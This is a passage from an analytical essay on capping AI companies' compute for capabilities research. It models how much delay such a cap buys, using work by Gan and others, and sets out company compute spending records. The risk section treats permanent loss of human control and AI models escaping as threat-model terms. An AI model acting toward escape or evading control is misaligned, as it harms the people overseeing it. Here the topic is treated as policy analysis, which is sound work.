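The separation of c from k also depends on AI doing nearly all the labour. Suppose that σ is 1, and that φ and (1 − γ)λ are both 0.6. If AI does all the labour, k is 0.2. If AI does only 70% of it, the feedback is weaker and k is 0.02, barely enough for acceleration. If the number of AI researchers is then cut to a quarter while the number of human researchers stays the same, AI's share of the labour drops to 37%, k drops to −0.18, and the acceleration stops. It resumes once algorithms have become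 about three and a half times as efficient, which restores enough AI labour. An early cut can therefore interrupt the loop as well as slow it, but it doesn't permanently prevent an explosion.

The value of k can also change over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes growth spurts that end by themselves. If AI speeds up only one of two necessary processes, the other eventually limits overall progress. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

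In another of their models, a cap on compute could limit how far capability rises, as well as delay it. They assume, as an extreme case, that better algorithms help only as far as the company has enough training compute to exploit them. With a fixed amount of training compute, capability then rises to a ceiling proportional to the square of that amount. Cutting the compute to a quarter would lower the ceiling to a sixteenth for as long as the restriction lasted. The truth is probably less extreme, but they cite good evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones.

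Reallocation could also strengthen an economic feedback loop. Companies use chips to serve customers and spend the earnings on new chips, some of which can go to research under a percentage cap. Cunningham and colleagues expect such loops to be slower than the loop through algorithms, but they could still matter a good deal over a delay of several years.

### From 64% to 15%

How much a cut slows research depends on the compute elasticity, the percentage by which research speed changes when research compute changes by 1%. For a large cut, one raises the ratio of new to old compute to the power of the elasticity. In Larsen and Dean's headline case, the capabilities share falls from 64% to 15%, so the ratio is 0.23:

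| Compute elasticity | Research speed after the cut | Time to make a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.65 of the old speed | 18.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 25 months |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 38 months |

This example keeps the company's total stock of chips fixed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5 and a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. If total compute stays fixed, halving the research share makes the company take about 1.4 times as long to reach every level of capability, so the takeoff ends 7.5 months late. If the company's compute keeps doubling every six months, the takeoff ends 4.1 months late.

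Gan assumes the 0.5, but spending figures give a rough check. If a company spends efficiently, the last dollar spent on chips brings as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that the elasticity of research effort to each input then equals that input's share of spending. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. The elasticity for compute was therefore at most about two thirds, and lower after allowing for duplicated work, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess for that time. It is probably too low now, because companies have since moved much more of their compute to research agents. Once AI does all the labour, the elasticity in Whitfill and Wu's model rises to λ itself. A company could therefore start near the top of the table and move down as it automates.

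The formula is less reliable for deep cuts because it holds the elasticity constant. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, cutting only the experiment compute to a quarter leaves 40% of the research effort, and cutting it to a sixteenth leaves 12%. A constant elasticity of 0.5 would give 50% and 25%. If the inputs are complements, each further cut of the same proportion removes a larger share of the remaining research effort.

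A capped company must also decide how much compute to use for the final training run of each model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that these runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. A company with that split could keep its final runs at full size and take the whole cut from experiments, leaving them with 15% of their old compute instead of 23%. Alternatively, it could shrink the final run in proportion to the overall cut. By the paper's estimate of how capability depends on training compute, the new model would then score about 9 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than it would with a full-size run. That is more than half the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

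### Are experiments a bottleneck?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI systems able to automate AI research could start a runaway loop without more chips. Based on how quickly past research effort improved AI algorithms, they argue that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. They also consider two other obstacles, the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the large amount of compute that experiments need, and find possible ways around both.

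The evidence shows only that this could happen. Eth and Davidson rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. The companies' researchers and chips both grew in number over the years those estimates cover, so the data cannot easily show what would happen if only the number of researchers grew. Companies also benefit from academic research, which nobody has counted properly. If academic effort grew more slowly than the companies' own, the usual figures overstate how fast total effort grew and so understate how much each unit of effort achieved.

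A loop that needs no additional chips may still run more slowly with fewer of them, so their claim does not imply that chips do not matter.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over this time, and companies spent a rising share of their budgets on it. That share should have fallen if compute and labour were complements. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

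But useful experiments may also have become larger. A method that works on a model the size of GPT-2 may fail on one the size of GPT-4, so researchers have to test it near the size of the model they want to build. Whitfill and Wu's second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train models. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. Companies still spent a rising share on experiments, which in this version suggests that researchers and experiments are complements. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible under the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

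The two versions differ on whether researchers need a certain amount of arithmetic or a certain number of tests at the current scale. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which is right. Their data are better for the first version. But if that version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result, and it changed the result completely.

Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The ratio is hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the true ratio over time would. This is a particular problem for the second version,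 because if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, leaving the regression little variation to work with except changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

The first version is also fragile. With data from 2020 onwards only, σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When they calculate compute prices differently, it falls to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but when σ is below 1, their theory allows an explosion only if φ is above 1. If φ were above 1, even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

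More recent theory has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes algorithms that let a company run more AI researchers per chip from algorithms that let AI take over tasks only people could do. But it explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it cannot show whether they would stop recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

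Whether experiments are a bottleneck matters more for forecasting an explosion than for deciding whether a cap would work. If they are, cutting their compute slows research a great deal, but an explosion is unlikely in the first place. If they are not, an explosion is more likely, and a cap that left out the chips running research agents would be weak. In the first table, a company with σ at 2.58 keeps 58% of its research effort after losing three quarters of its experiment compute, so the cap has to cover the agents' chips as well.

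### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the whole loop, so they don't need to know σ. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of them ask whether to expect AI capabilities to accelerate. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI could keep it going with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs.

Their loop has three links, and they multiply the strengths of the links together. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

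The first link is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, so this link has a strength of about 1. The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI, which is a strength of 6.5 in the paper's units. The third is the effect of more capable AI on research effort. The paper has almost no direct evidence for this link, so it calculates how strong the link must be for the three strengths to multiply to at least 1. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

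The economists compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher, to see how close companies are to the threshold. Studies from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not show conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain in staff productivity is worth less than the same gain in research effort, because research also needs chips.

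This is weak evidence that the loop does not yet sustain itself. The 9% is an average, and the economists expect the true figure to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the figure would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. In one estimate they list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research inputs, that would lower the threshold to about 7%.

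The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it has cost more research spending than the last, according to Noahpinion's summary of their post. They also estimate a model of the self-improvement loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. However, spending is an imperfect measure of research effort, because companies may also be paying more for the same researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that nobody has a good price index for AI research to correct for this.

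An explosion can happen even if ideas get harder to find, which the model represents as φ below 1. If compute and labour are substitutes, an explosion requires only that φ and λ add up to more than 1. In chip research, for example, productivity per researcher has fallen steeply. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades or so. Density therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of researchers. If denser chips could themselves have done this research, and labour had been its only constraint, the loop would have been far above the threshold for an explosion.

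For AI, Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply about one doubling of efficiency for each doubling of research inputs. This is almost exactly the threshold for an explosion when compute and labour are substitutes, so small errors in the data could change whether the model predicts one.

### Could clever AI do without the chips?

A capped company would have a strong incentive to use compute efficiently, and its AI researchers might be very good at it. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whom Noahpinion quotes, expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it works faster and never stops. With that much labour available, the company could design each experiment far more carefully. In the online summary of their paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson say that better algorithms have historically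 let experiments and training runs use less compute. They suggest that both could keep getting faster as AI improves.

Reducing the compute each experiment needs helps less if researchers always need to test near the frontier. Whitfill and Wu point out that an algorithm that makes experiments more efficient makes the frontier model more efficient by the same proportion. The company can then train a more powerful frontier model, but it can't run more experiments at that model's scale. For a similar reason, a company under the cap could still run as many near-frontier experiments as before if it shrank its frontier training runs by the same proportion as its experiments. Its models would be weaker than without the cap, but a shortage of experiments would not slow its search for better algorithms.

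AI could also learn to predict more from small experiments. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from tests that use a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run, they can do a thousand tests with the compute of one run. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI will be no better at this than people are. Nothing in the theory justifies that assumption, and if AI did become much better at it, experiments would no longer be much of a bottleneck.

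But AI agents that do research need chips too. Patel's researcher works day and night on hardware that the company could use for something else, and designing an experiment more carefully takes more inference. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, the company would therefore save compute on experiments by using more for inference, and both count toward the cap. This is a good reply to the objection if the cap covers the agents' compute, but not if it restricts only training runs or experiments.

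The company can still reduce the compute its AI researchers need. With 23% of its former research compute, it could run as many of them as before once its algorithms were a little over four times as efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, that would take about 16 months. In practice it would take longer, because the cap would also slow research on algorithmic efficiency.

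## Simulations of how much delay a compute cap would buy

The compute elasticity determines how much a compute cut slows research. The delay in months also depends on how long takeoff would otherwise last and how many chips the company adds in the meantime. The AI Futures Project has simulated limits on research compute with its AI Futures Model, which forecasts how progress speeds up as AI takes over the research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a simpler model whose main results readers can check by hand.

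### The AI Futures Project's runs

In August, the AI Futures Project simulated its compute floors, starting when companies reach the Automated Coder. The floors leave 5% of compute for capabilities research, or effectively 10% with the assumed spillover from safety research, so the simulation also applies to a company that uses 90% of its compute to serve customers. The group ran the model with Lifland's median assumptions and again with those of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. It also simulated floors that began at different dates, and its nine-month rule on the age of models.

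The August post shows its results as graphs and gives no delays in its text, so there is no stated figure to compare with Larsen and Dean's later estimate of a year. According to the text, progress under the nine-month rule is faster than under the floors at low levels of capability and slower at high levels.

Larsen and Dean's rough estimate is for a 15% cap starting in January 2027, which may be well before the Automated Coder arrives. Any such estimate depends on takeoff forecasts, which vary widely. Gan notes that the AI Futures Model's median forecasts put AI that dominates top human experts between 9 and 18 months after the Automated Coder. The model's 90th percentiles for the same stretch are much longer, at anywhere between 3.6 and 15.5 years.

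### Gan's equation for the pace of research

Gan's model covers the same stretch of time. Capability, C, is 0 at the Automated Coder and 1 when AI dominates top experts. It rises at the pace

dC/dt = p(C) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the company's total compute and x is the share that goes to capabilities research, so xK is the research compute. The exponent ε (epsilon) is the compute elasticity. The function p(C) measures how productive research is with an AI model of capability C. It rises as AI models improve, which is how the equation represents recursive self-improvement.

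Gan fills in the equation with these values:

| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Compute shares at full speed | 50% capabilities research, 5% safety, 45% customers | Gan's assumption |
| Compute elasticity | 0.5 | Gan's assumption |
| Total compute | doubles every six months | Gan's assumption, which matches the recent growth of Anthropic's compute spending |
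| Research speed at the end, for the same compute | 10 times the speed at the start | Gan's assumption |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |

Progress accelerates sharply under these assumptions. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

The model is much simpler than a real company. It has one kind of research compute, covering experiments, training runs and research agents, and it holds the elasticity constant however deep the cut. Gan calls the model's compute growth a fast case because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing companies and spending isn't the same as physical compute. The model's simplicity does make it easy to see which assumption produces which result.

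### The 15% cap, worked by hand

Gan does not analyse Larsen and Dean's cap, so the delays below are hand calculations using Gan's equation. Suppose a company would finish takeoff in 18 months if it kept 64% of its compute in capabilities research, but it cuts this share to 15% on the first day.

Dividing the equation by p(C) and adding up over time gives a simple rule. To reach any level of capability, a company has to accumulate a fixed amount of (xK)^ε, which Gan calls research capacity. With an elasticity of one half and compute that doubles every six months, research capacity doubles every twelve months. The amount a company has accumulated by month t is then proportional to

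2^(t/12) − 1

At full speed, takeoff ends at month 18, when this expression equals 1.83. The cap multiplies research capacity by the square root of 15/64, which is 0.484. The capped company therefore finishes at the month T for which

0.484 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 1.83

The solution is T = 27. The cap turns 18 months into about 27, a delay of nine months.

The function p(C) no longer appears in the result. A stronger feedback loop would shorten the 18 months that takeoff lasts at full speed, but once we fix that length, it doesn't matter how much of the speed comes from AI improving itself.

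If the company's compute did not grow, and takeoff at full speed still took 18 months, the capped company would need 18/0.484 months, or about 37, which is a delay of 19 months. Growth in compute cuts that delay by more than half, to nine months.

The delay also depends on how fast takeoff would have been without the cap:

| Takeoff at full speed | Takeoff under the cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.7 months | 2.7 months |
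| 9 months | 15.2 months | 6.2 months |
| 18 months | 27.1 months | 9.1 months |
| 36 months | 47.4 months | 11.4 months |

A cap therefore adds the least time to the fast takeoffs that people fear most, although it lengthens them by the largest proportion. A three-month takeoff lasts almost six months under the cap, which could matter a great deal to someone who needs a month to test each model.

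The same method gives a rough estimate for the August floors. A company whose share fell from 64% to 10%, the effective share after spillover from safety research, would take about 30 months. Without spillover, its share would fall to 5% and it would take about 35 months. On these assumptions, failing to separate safety research from capabilities research shortens the delay by about five months, so the effort Larsen and Dean put into classifying mixed research seems worthwhile.

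### Why the delay has a ceiling

In this model, cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 15% delays the end of takeoff by at most about 12.6 months, however long takeoff would have lasted. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, its research compute returns to its original level after 12.6 months. From then on, the capped company has the same research compute each month as the uncapped company had from the start. It also has whatever it learned in the meantime, so the delay must be shorter than 12.6 months.

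This argument doesn't use the elasticity, so the ceiling holds even if Gan's value of one half is wrong. The elasticity only affects how close the delay comes to the ceiling. With an 18-month takeoff, the delay is 6.5 months if the elasticity is 0.3 and 11 months if it is 0.8. Much of the dispute over whether research depends more on chips or on clever researchers therefore concerns a difference of less than five months in the delay.

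The growth rate of compute matters more. If compute doubled once a year instead of twice, the ceiling would be about 25 months, and the delay to an 18-month takeoff would be about 12 months instead of nine. Gan assumes that the cap does not affect how many chips the company owns, because companies commit to buying them years in advance. The assumption could fail over a longer period, since a company might buy fewer chips if it can't use them for research, or more if serving customers turns out to be very profitable.

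Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year fits this analysis quite well. Their cap begins in January 2027, so it would probably run for some time before takeoff starts, and the longer it runs, the closer the delay gets to the ceiling. If the explosion would otherwise have come three years after the cap began, the formula gives a delay of just over 11 months. This agreement is weak support for their figure, because Gan takes the 18 months from the same group. It does show that reaching an estimate of about a year doesn't require an elaborate simulation, since a fourfold cut followed by two doublings of total compute is enough.

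### A cap on shares or a cap on compute

The ceiling exists only because a 15% cap lets research compute grow along with everything else. An absolute cap, which fixes the amount of research compute, has no such ceiling, and in Gan's equation it is far stronger:

| Rule, from the start of an 18-month takeoff | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| No limit | 18 months |
| Share cut from 64% to 15%, total compute keeps growing | 27 months |
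| Research compute frozen at its starting amount, with no cut | 32 months |
| Research compute cut to 15% of the starting stock, then frozen | 65 months |

A company that gave up none of its research chips, but added no more, would take nearly five months longer than one that moved three quarters of its research compute elsewhere and then let research grow again. (The 32 and 65 months are longer than the earlier 37-month case would suggest because here the 18-month takeoff depends on new chips arriving, and the freeze takes them away.)

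Whitfill and colleagues give a related reason to focus on compute growth. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, and in their model halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If so, a single cut in the research share delays the company by some number of months before progress returns to its old rate, while a limit on growth slows progress for as long as it lasts.

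ChinaTalk uses similar reasoning to reassure people who worry about the American lead. Because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect. This is a fair reply to the fear that the US would fall far behind, but it also suggests that a share cap would not slow AI progress much.

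A regulator could turn a share cap into an absolute one by lowering the percentage on a schedule. To hold research compute constant while total compute doubles every six months, the cap would have to fall from 15% to 7.5% after six months and to 3.75% after a year. Companies would find this much harder to accept than a fixed 15%, and small errors in classifying research would matter more as the cap fell. Misclassifying 2% of total compute would be an error equal to about an eighth of the allowance at 15% and more than half of it at 3.75%.

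Under the 15% cap, a company can gain one more research chip by buying about seven chips and using the other six for something else. Big companies can afford to do this more than small ones, so the cap preserves the leader's advantage. An absolute cap at the same level for every company would remove that advantage, along with the incentive to buy extra chips just to raise the research allowance. But it would restrict only the largest companies at first, and someone would have to choose the number and defend it as chips and algorithms improved. Larsen and Dean's percentage cap avoids this argument, which may make it easier to adopt quickly. The delay it provides is limited, so the hard cap proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum is the better model if the slowdown has to last for several years.

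### When the delay comes

A share cap and a model-age rule can produce similar delays at very different stages. If research in Gan's equation must use a model that is nine months old, p(C) depends on the capability the company had reached nine months earlier. Working through the equation on that basis gives these times:

| | First half of the capability scale | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
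| Full speed | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18 months |
| 15% cap | 23.4 months | 3.6 months | 27 months |
| Nine-month rule | 19.6 months | 6 months | 25.6 months |

This matches what the AI Futures Project says about its own runs. The share cap adds only about three weeks to the second half, because by then the company has several times the compute it had when the cap began. The nine-month rule doubles the length of the second half, when models improve fastest.

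### From delay to risk

Gan also models the chance of a catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI. The hazard is the probability per month that this happens if it hasn't happened already:

hazard = [h(C) + g(C) × dC/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(C), is what Gan calls state risk. It builds up each month that a company has a model of capability C, because the model has repeated chances to escape or do harm. The second is step risk, which builds up with each gain in capability because nobody fully knows the properties of a newly trained model. A given gain carries the same step risk however long it takes. S is safety knowledge, which reduces both risks. Adding about 0.7 to S halves the hazard from then on.

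Slowing down therefore means the company spends more months with each dangerous model, but it has learned more about safety by the time it builds the next one. Which effect is larger depends on how productive safety research is.

Gan could not measure the productivity of safety research, and instead derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that good regulation could reduce the probability of takeover from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, and sets the productivity to match. In the model, half of the learning about safety continues without any dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so quadrupling the share makes learning 1.5 times as fast overall. Gan also assumes that half of the risk at full speed is state risk, and that three quarters of the total risk comes in the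 second half of the capability scale.

With the 15% cap, these equations give a catastrophe probability of about 54% if safety research keeps its old share. If safety's share also rises by as much as in Larsen and Dean's example, from 4% to 11%, the probability falls to about 34%. These are again hand calculations, and they shouldn't persuade anyone that a cap would work, because the model assumes that an extra year is very valuable, which makes nine months valuable too. Even if a year is as valuable as the AI Futures Project thinks, a cap that buys most of a year still leaves about a one in three chance of catastrophe with the larger safety share, which fits Larsen and Dean's view that a year probably isn't enough.

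If safety research is less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, a slightly slower pace raises the total risk, because the extra months of exposure add more risk than what researchers learn in that time removes. Gan finds this for small changes around one particular allocation, so the result doesn't show whether the 15% cap would raise or lower the risk. The case for delay depends on how much researchers would learn from weaker models that still applies to stronger ones.

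### Customers or capabilities research?

Gan mainly asks where extra compute for safety research should come from. If a company takes it from customers, every new capability arrives when it would have anyway, but taking it from capabilities research slows progress. Larsen and Dean would take it from capabilities research and also give customers more compute.

Gan compares the two sources of compute by the services that customers lose. The main case allows customers to lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff, and allows each level of capability to arrive up to 12 months late. The comparison starts with about 15% of compute going to safety, 50% to capabilities research and the rest to customers. From there, moving a small amount of compute out of capabilities research reduces risk 25% more than taking it from customers, because it gives safety researchers more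 time.

But the delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the end of takeoff, when the company no longer needs chips for capabilities research and can use them to serve customers. The second wait matters more if customers could use more of those chips. Taking compute from customers hurts them as much as taking it from capabilities research when they could use 63.5% of the company's compute after takeoff. If they could use more than that, the compute for extra safety research should come from their share; otherwise it should come from capabilities research.

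This threshold depends on Gan's other assumptions. If capabilities research starts with more than 64% of compute, the redirected compute should come from research no matter how much customers could use later, because taking a percentage point from a large research budget causes little delay. Larsen and Dean's example company is right at 64%. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the compute should come from research. But some of that spending serves free users, so the true share for research may be below 64%.

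Gan's argument supports moving compute away from capabilities research, but not by as much as proposed. When customers cannot use any extra share of compute, the best fixed rule in the main case cuts research from 50% to 41% and delays the end of takeoff by just over a month. Even when the limit on lost services is six times as high, the best fixed rule leaves research with 20%. A 15% cap makes sense only to someone who thinks extra time is worth more than it is in Gan's model, for example because governments need it to negotiate.

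### The fall from 75% to 51%

Gan finds that extra safety research can reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% within the 11.5% limit on lost services. All of the compute for this research is taken from customer services. Capabilities research keeps its 50% share, so AI advances as fast as before. Letting the company cut capabilities research as well lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

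Much of the gain comes from doing more of the safety research early. A constant safety share of 14.8% would reduce the probability to 57.7%. The better plan starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research, then lowers the share step by step to 5% by the middle of the capability scale. What the company learns early helps at every later stage. Customers also lose less early on, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with.

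Gan's advice to spend early seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's view that time late in takeoff is worth more because stronger AI can help with safety research. They differ because Gan's main case assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every stage. The best plan would shift safety compute towards the end, relative to what customers receive, only if productivity rose more than threefold over takeoff. Such a rise is plausible in a model where capabilities research speeds up tenfold. If AI helps safety research nearly as much as it helps capabilities research, Gan's advice could be wrong.

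The risk levels are even less reliable than the advice. If the starting probability is 25% instead of 75%, the same kind of plan reduces it to 14%. If a year's pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 50% rather than to 40%, the plan reduces it to 58% instead of 51%. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does. In a variant where models remain as dangerous afterwards until safety knowledge catches up, a constant rule with about the same safety share as before leaves the probability at 99%. Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

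Gan also tests which information would most help a regulator before it sets fixed shares. In the main case, learning whether safety research also advances capabilities could reduce risk by up to 5.9 percentage points, but learning whether safety research is weak would not improve the worst outcome. This gives auditors another reason to examine what safety compute produces as well as how much of it there is.

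### Adding a rival

The 15% cap and the calculations so far concern a company or country whose rivals do not respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind. At first, the second country gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but this source runs out as the gap closes. It therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely, twice its original lag. Both the lag and the 12-month figure come from the AI Futures Project, so the model shows how such a figure could arise but does not test it.

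The rival changes which kind of delay is best. If it keeps racing, a model-age rule or a ceiling on monthly risk makes the leader safer but raises the risk for the world as a whole, because both rules slow the leader most towards the end of takeoff, when the rival can catch up and have very capable AI of its own. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period. A share cap's early delay, which looks wasteful for a country acting alone, is therefore less of a drawback when a rival is close behind.

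Growth in compute also weakens an agreement between the two countries. If both stop capabilities research but keep installing chips, a country that secretly resumes can use all the new chips. In Gan's example, the time the weaker country would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later, even though neither country's AI has improved. The other country has less time to notice and respond as the pause goes on, so it needs more monitoring. With the costs Gan assumes, both countries would still find the agreement worthwhile until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about month 32, still well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

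## Company records: where the compute goes and what it has bought

The simulations assume a split of compute. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, and Gan's uses 50%. AI companies rarely publish the real split, so the best figures come from documents they prepared for investors.

### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors that September. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was only part of the cost, because OpenAI was spreading that cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion. Research and development (R&D), which includes both training and research compute, then took $5 billion of $6.8 billion, or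 74%. Assuming three years would raise the share only to 77%.

Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it combined ranges for the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly rent ($1.50 to $3 per chip). It estimated that the final runs cost about $500 million in total, a tenth of the R&D total. The rest paid for experiments, data generation and other research.

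These figures are now two years old. They include projections for the last quarter of 2024 and omit whatever Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. But they help explain Whitfill and Wu's odd ratio, in which research compute was a third of training compute. OpenAI's reported training bill was about six times the cost of its final runs, so "training" probably included many experiments, and the ratio may reflect OpenAI's bookkeeping more than how it did research.

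Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. A limit on individual training runs would therefore miss most of these companies' R&D compute use.

### Anthropic's share offering

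In October 2026, Anthropic published the accounts that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Its cost of revenue, which is roughly what it costs to run Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion. Serving paying customers therefore accounted for at most 27% of compute spending, so Gan concludes that at least 73% went elsewhere. Gan's lower bound for the share that went elsewhere in 2025 is 62%.

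Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. That puts R&D at 60% of the total, close to what the accounts later implied, which is some reason to trust the similar reconstruction for OpenAI.

The 73% includes free users. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that they cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use. Anthropic has estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute, but it measured only one week and used rough labels. If the 6% applies to the whole 66%, safety research takes about 4% of all compute, which leaves 62% for other research, training and internal use.

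Larsen and Dean's example company, with 4% in safety and 64% in capabilities research, is therefore realistic.

| Company and period | Compute spending | Outside paying customers | R&D and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | no figure | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | no figure | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at least 56% | at least 51% |
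| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least 73% | at least 66% |

The shares change quickly, and in opposite directions at the two companies. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years, yet the share of its compute spending that went to serving paying customers fell from 44% to 27%.

Newer figures cover total compute but not how the companies divide it among uses. Sacra, an investor-research site, puts Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 at $9.86 billion, more than in the whole first half of the year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch puts Google DeepMind's total at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because outsiders cannot tell how Google divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its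 other products.

Comparing companies' research shares also requires care. Both OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, but OpenAI did not before 2026. OpenAI's accounts therefore leave out some of the chips that served its models to customers, so its research share looks larger than it would under Anthropic's method.

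### What a bill for compute leaves out

An auditor enforcing a cap would count chip-hours, but these records are in dollars, and shares measured in the two units can differ a good deal. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more per unit than capacity bought in advance. If Anthropic used that compute to serve customers, their share of spending would overstate their share of chip-hours.

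Another problem is that paid-for chips can sit idle. Anthropic pays for capacity as it becomes available, whether or not the company has work for it. Denain and Wu point out that research leaves chips idle more often than a final training run does, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys less computation than a dollar spent on final training. If a cap counts chip-hours, a company can do more research within it by keeping its research chips busier.

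Internal inference is probably the most important gap in these records. Anthropic's accounts combine inference for the agents that run its experiments with inference for Claude to help its lawyers draft contracts. Larsen and Dean would count only the first as capabilities research. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Coding-agent spending by OpenAI researchers is doubling roughly every month* (2026). Epoch values this use at the prices customers pay, which can be far above what the computation costs OpenAI.

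Companies can also choose a narrow definition of a project's cost. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs they used to train V3. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including discarded models. They concede that basic research remains a grey area, since it may contribute to several models or to none. A cap on all capabilities research largely avoids this problem, because an auditor does not have to assign each experiment to a particular model.

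### How much could move

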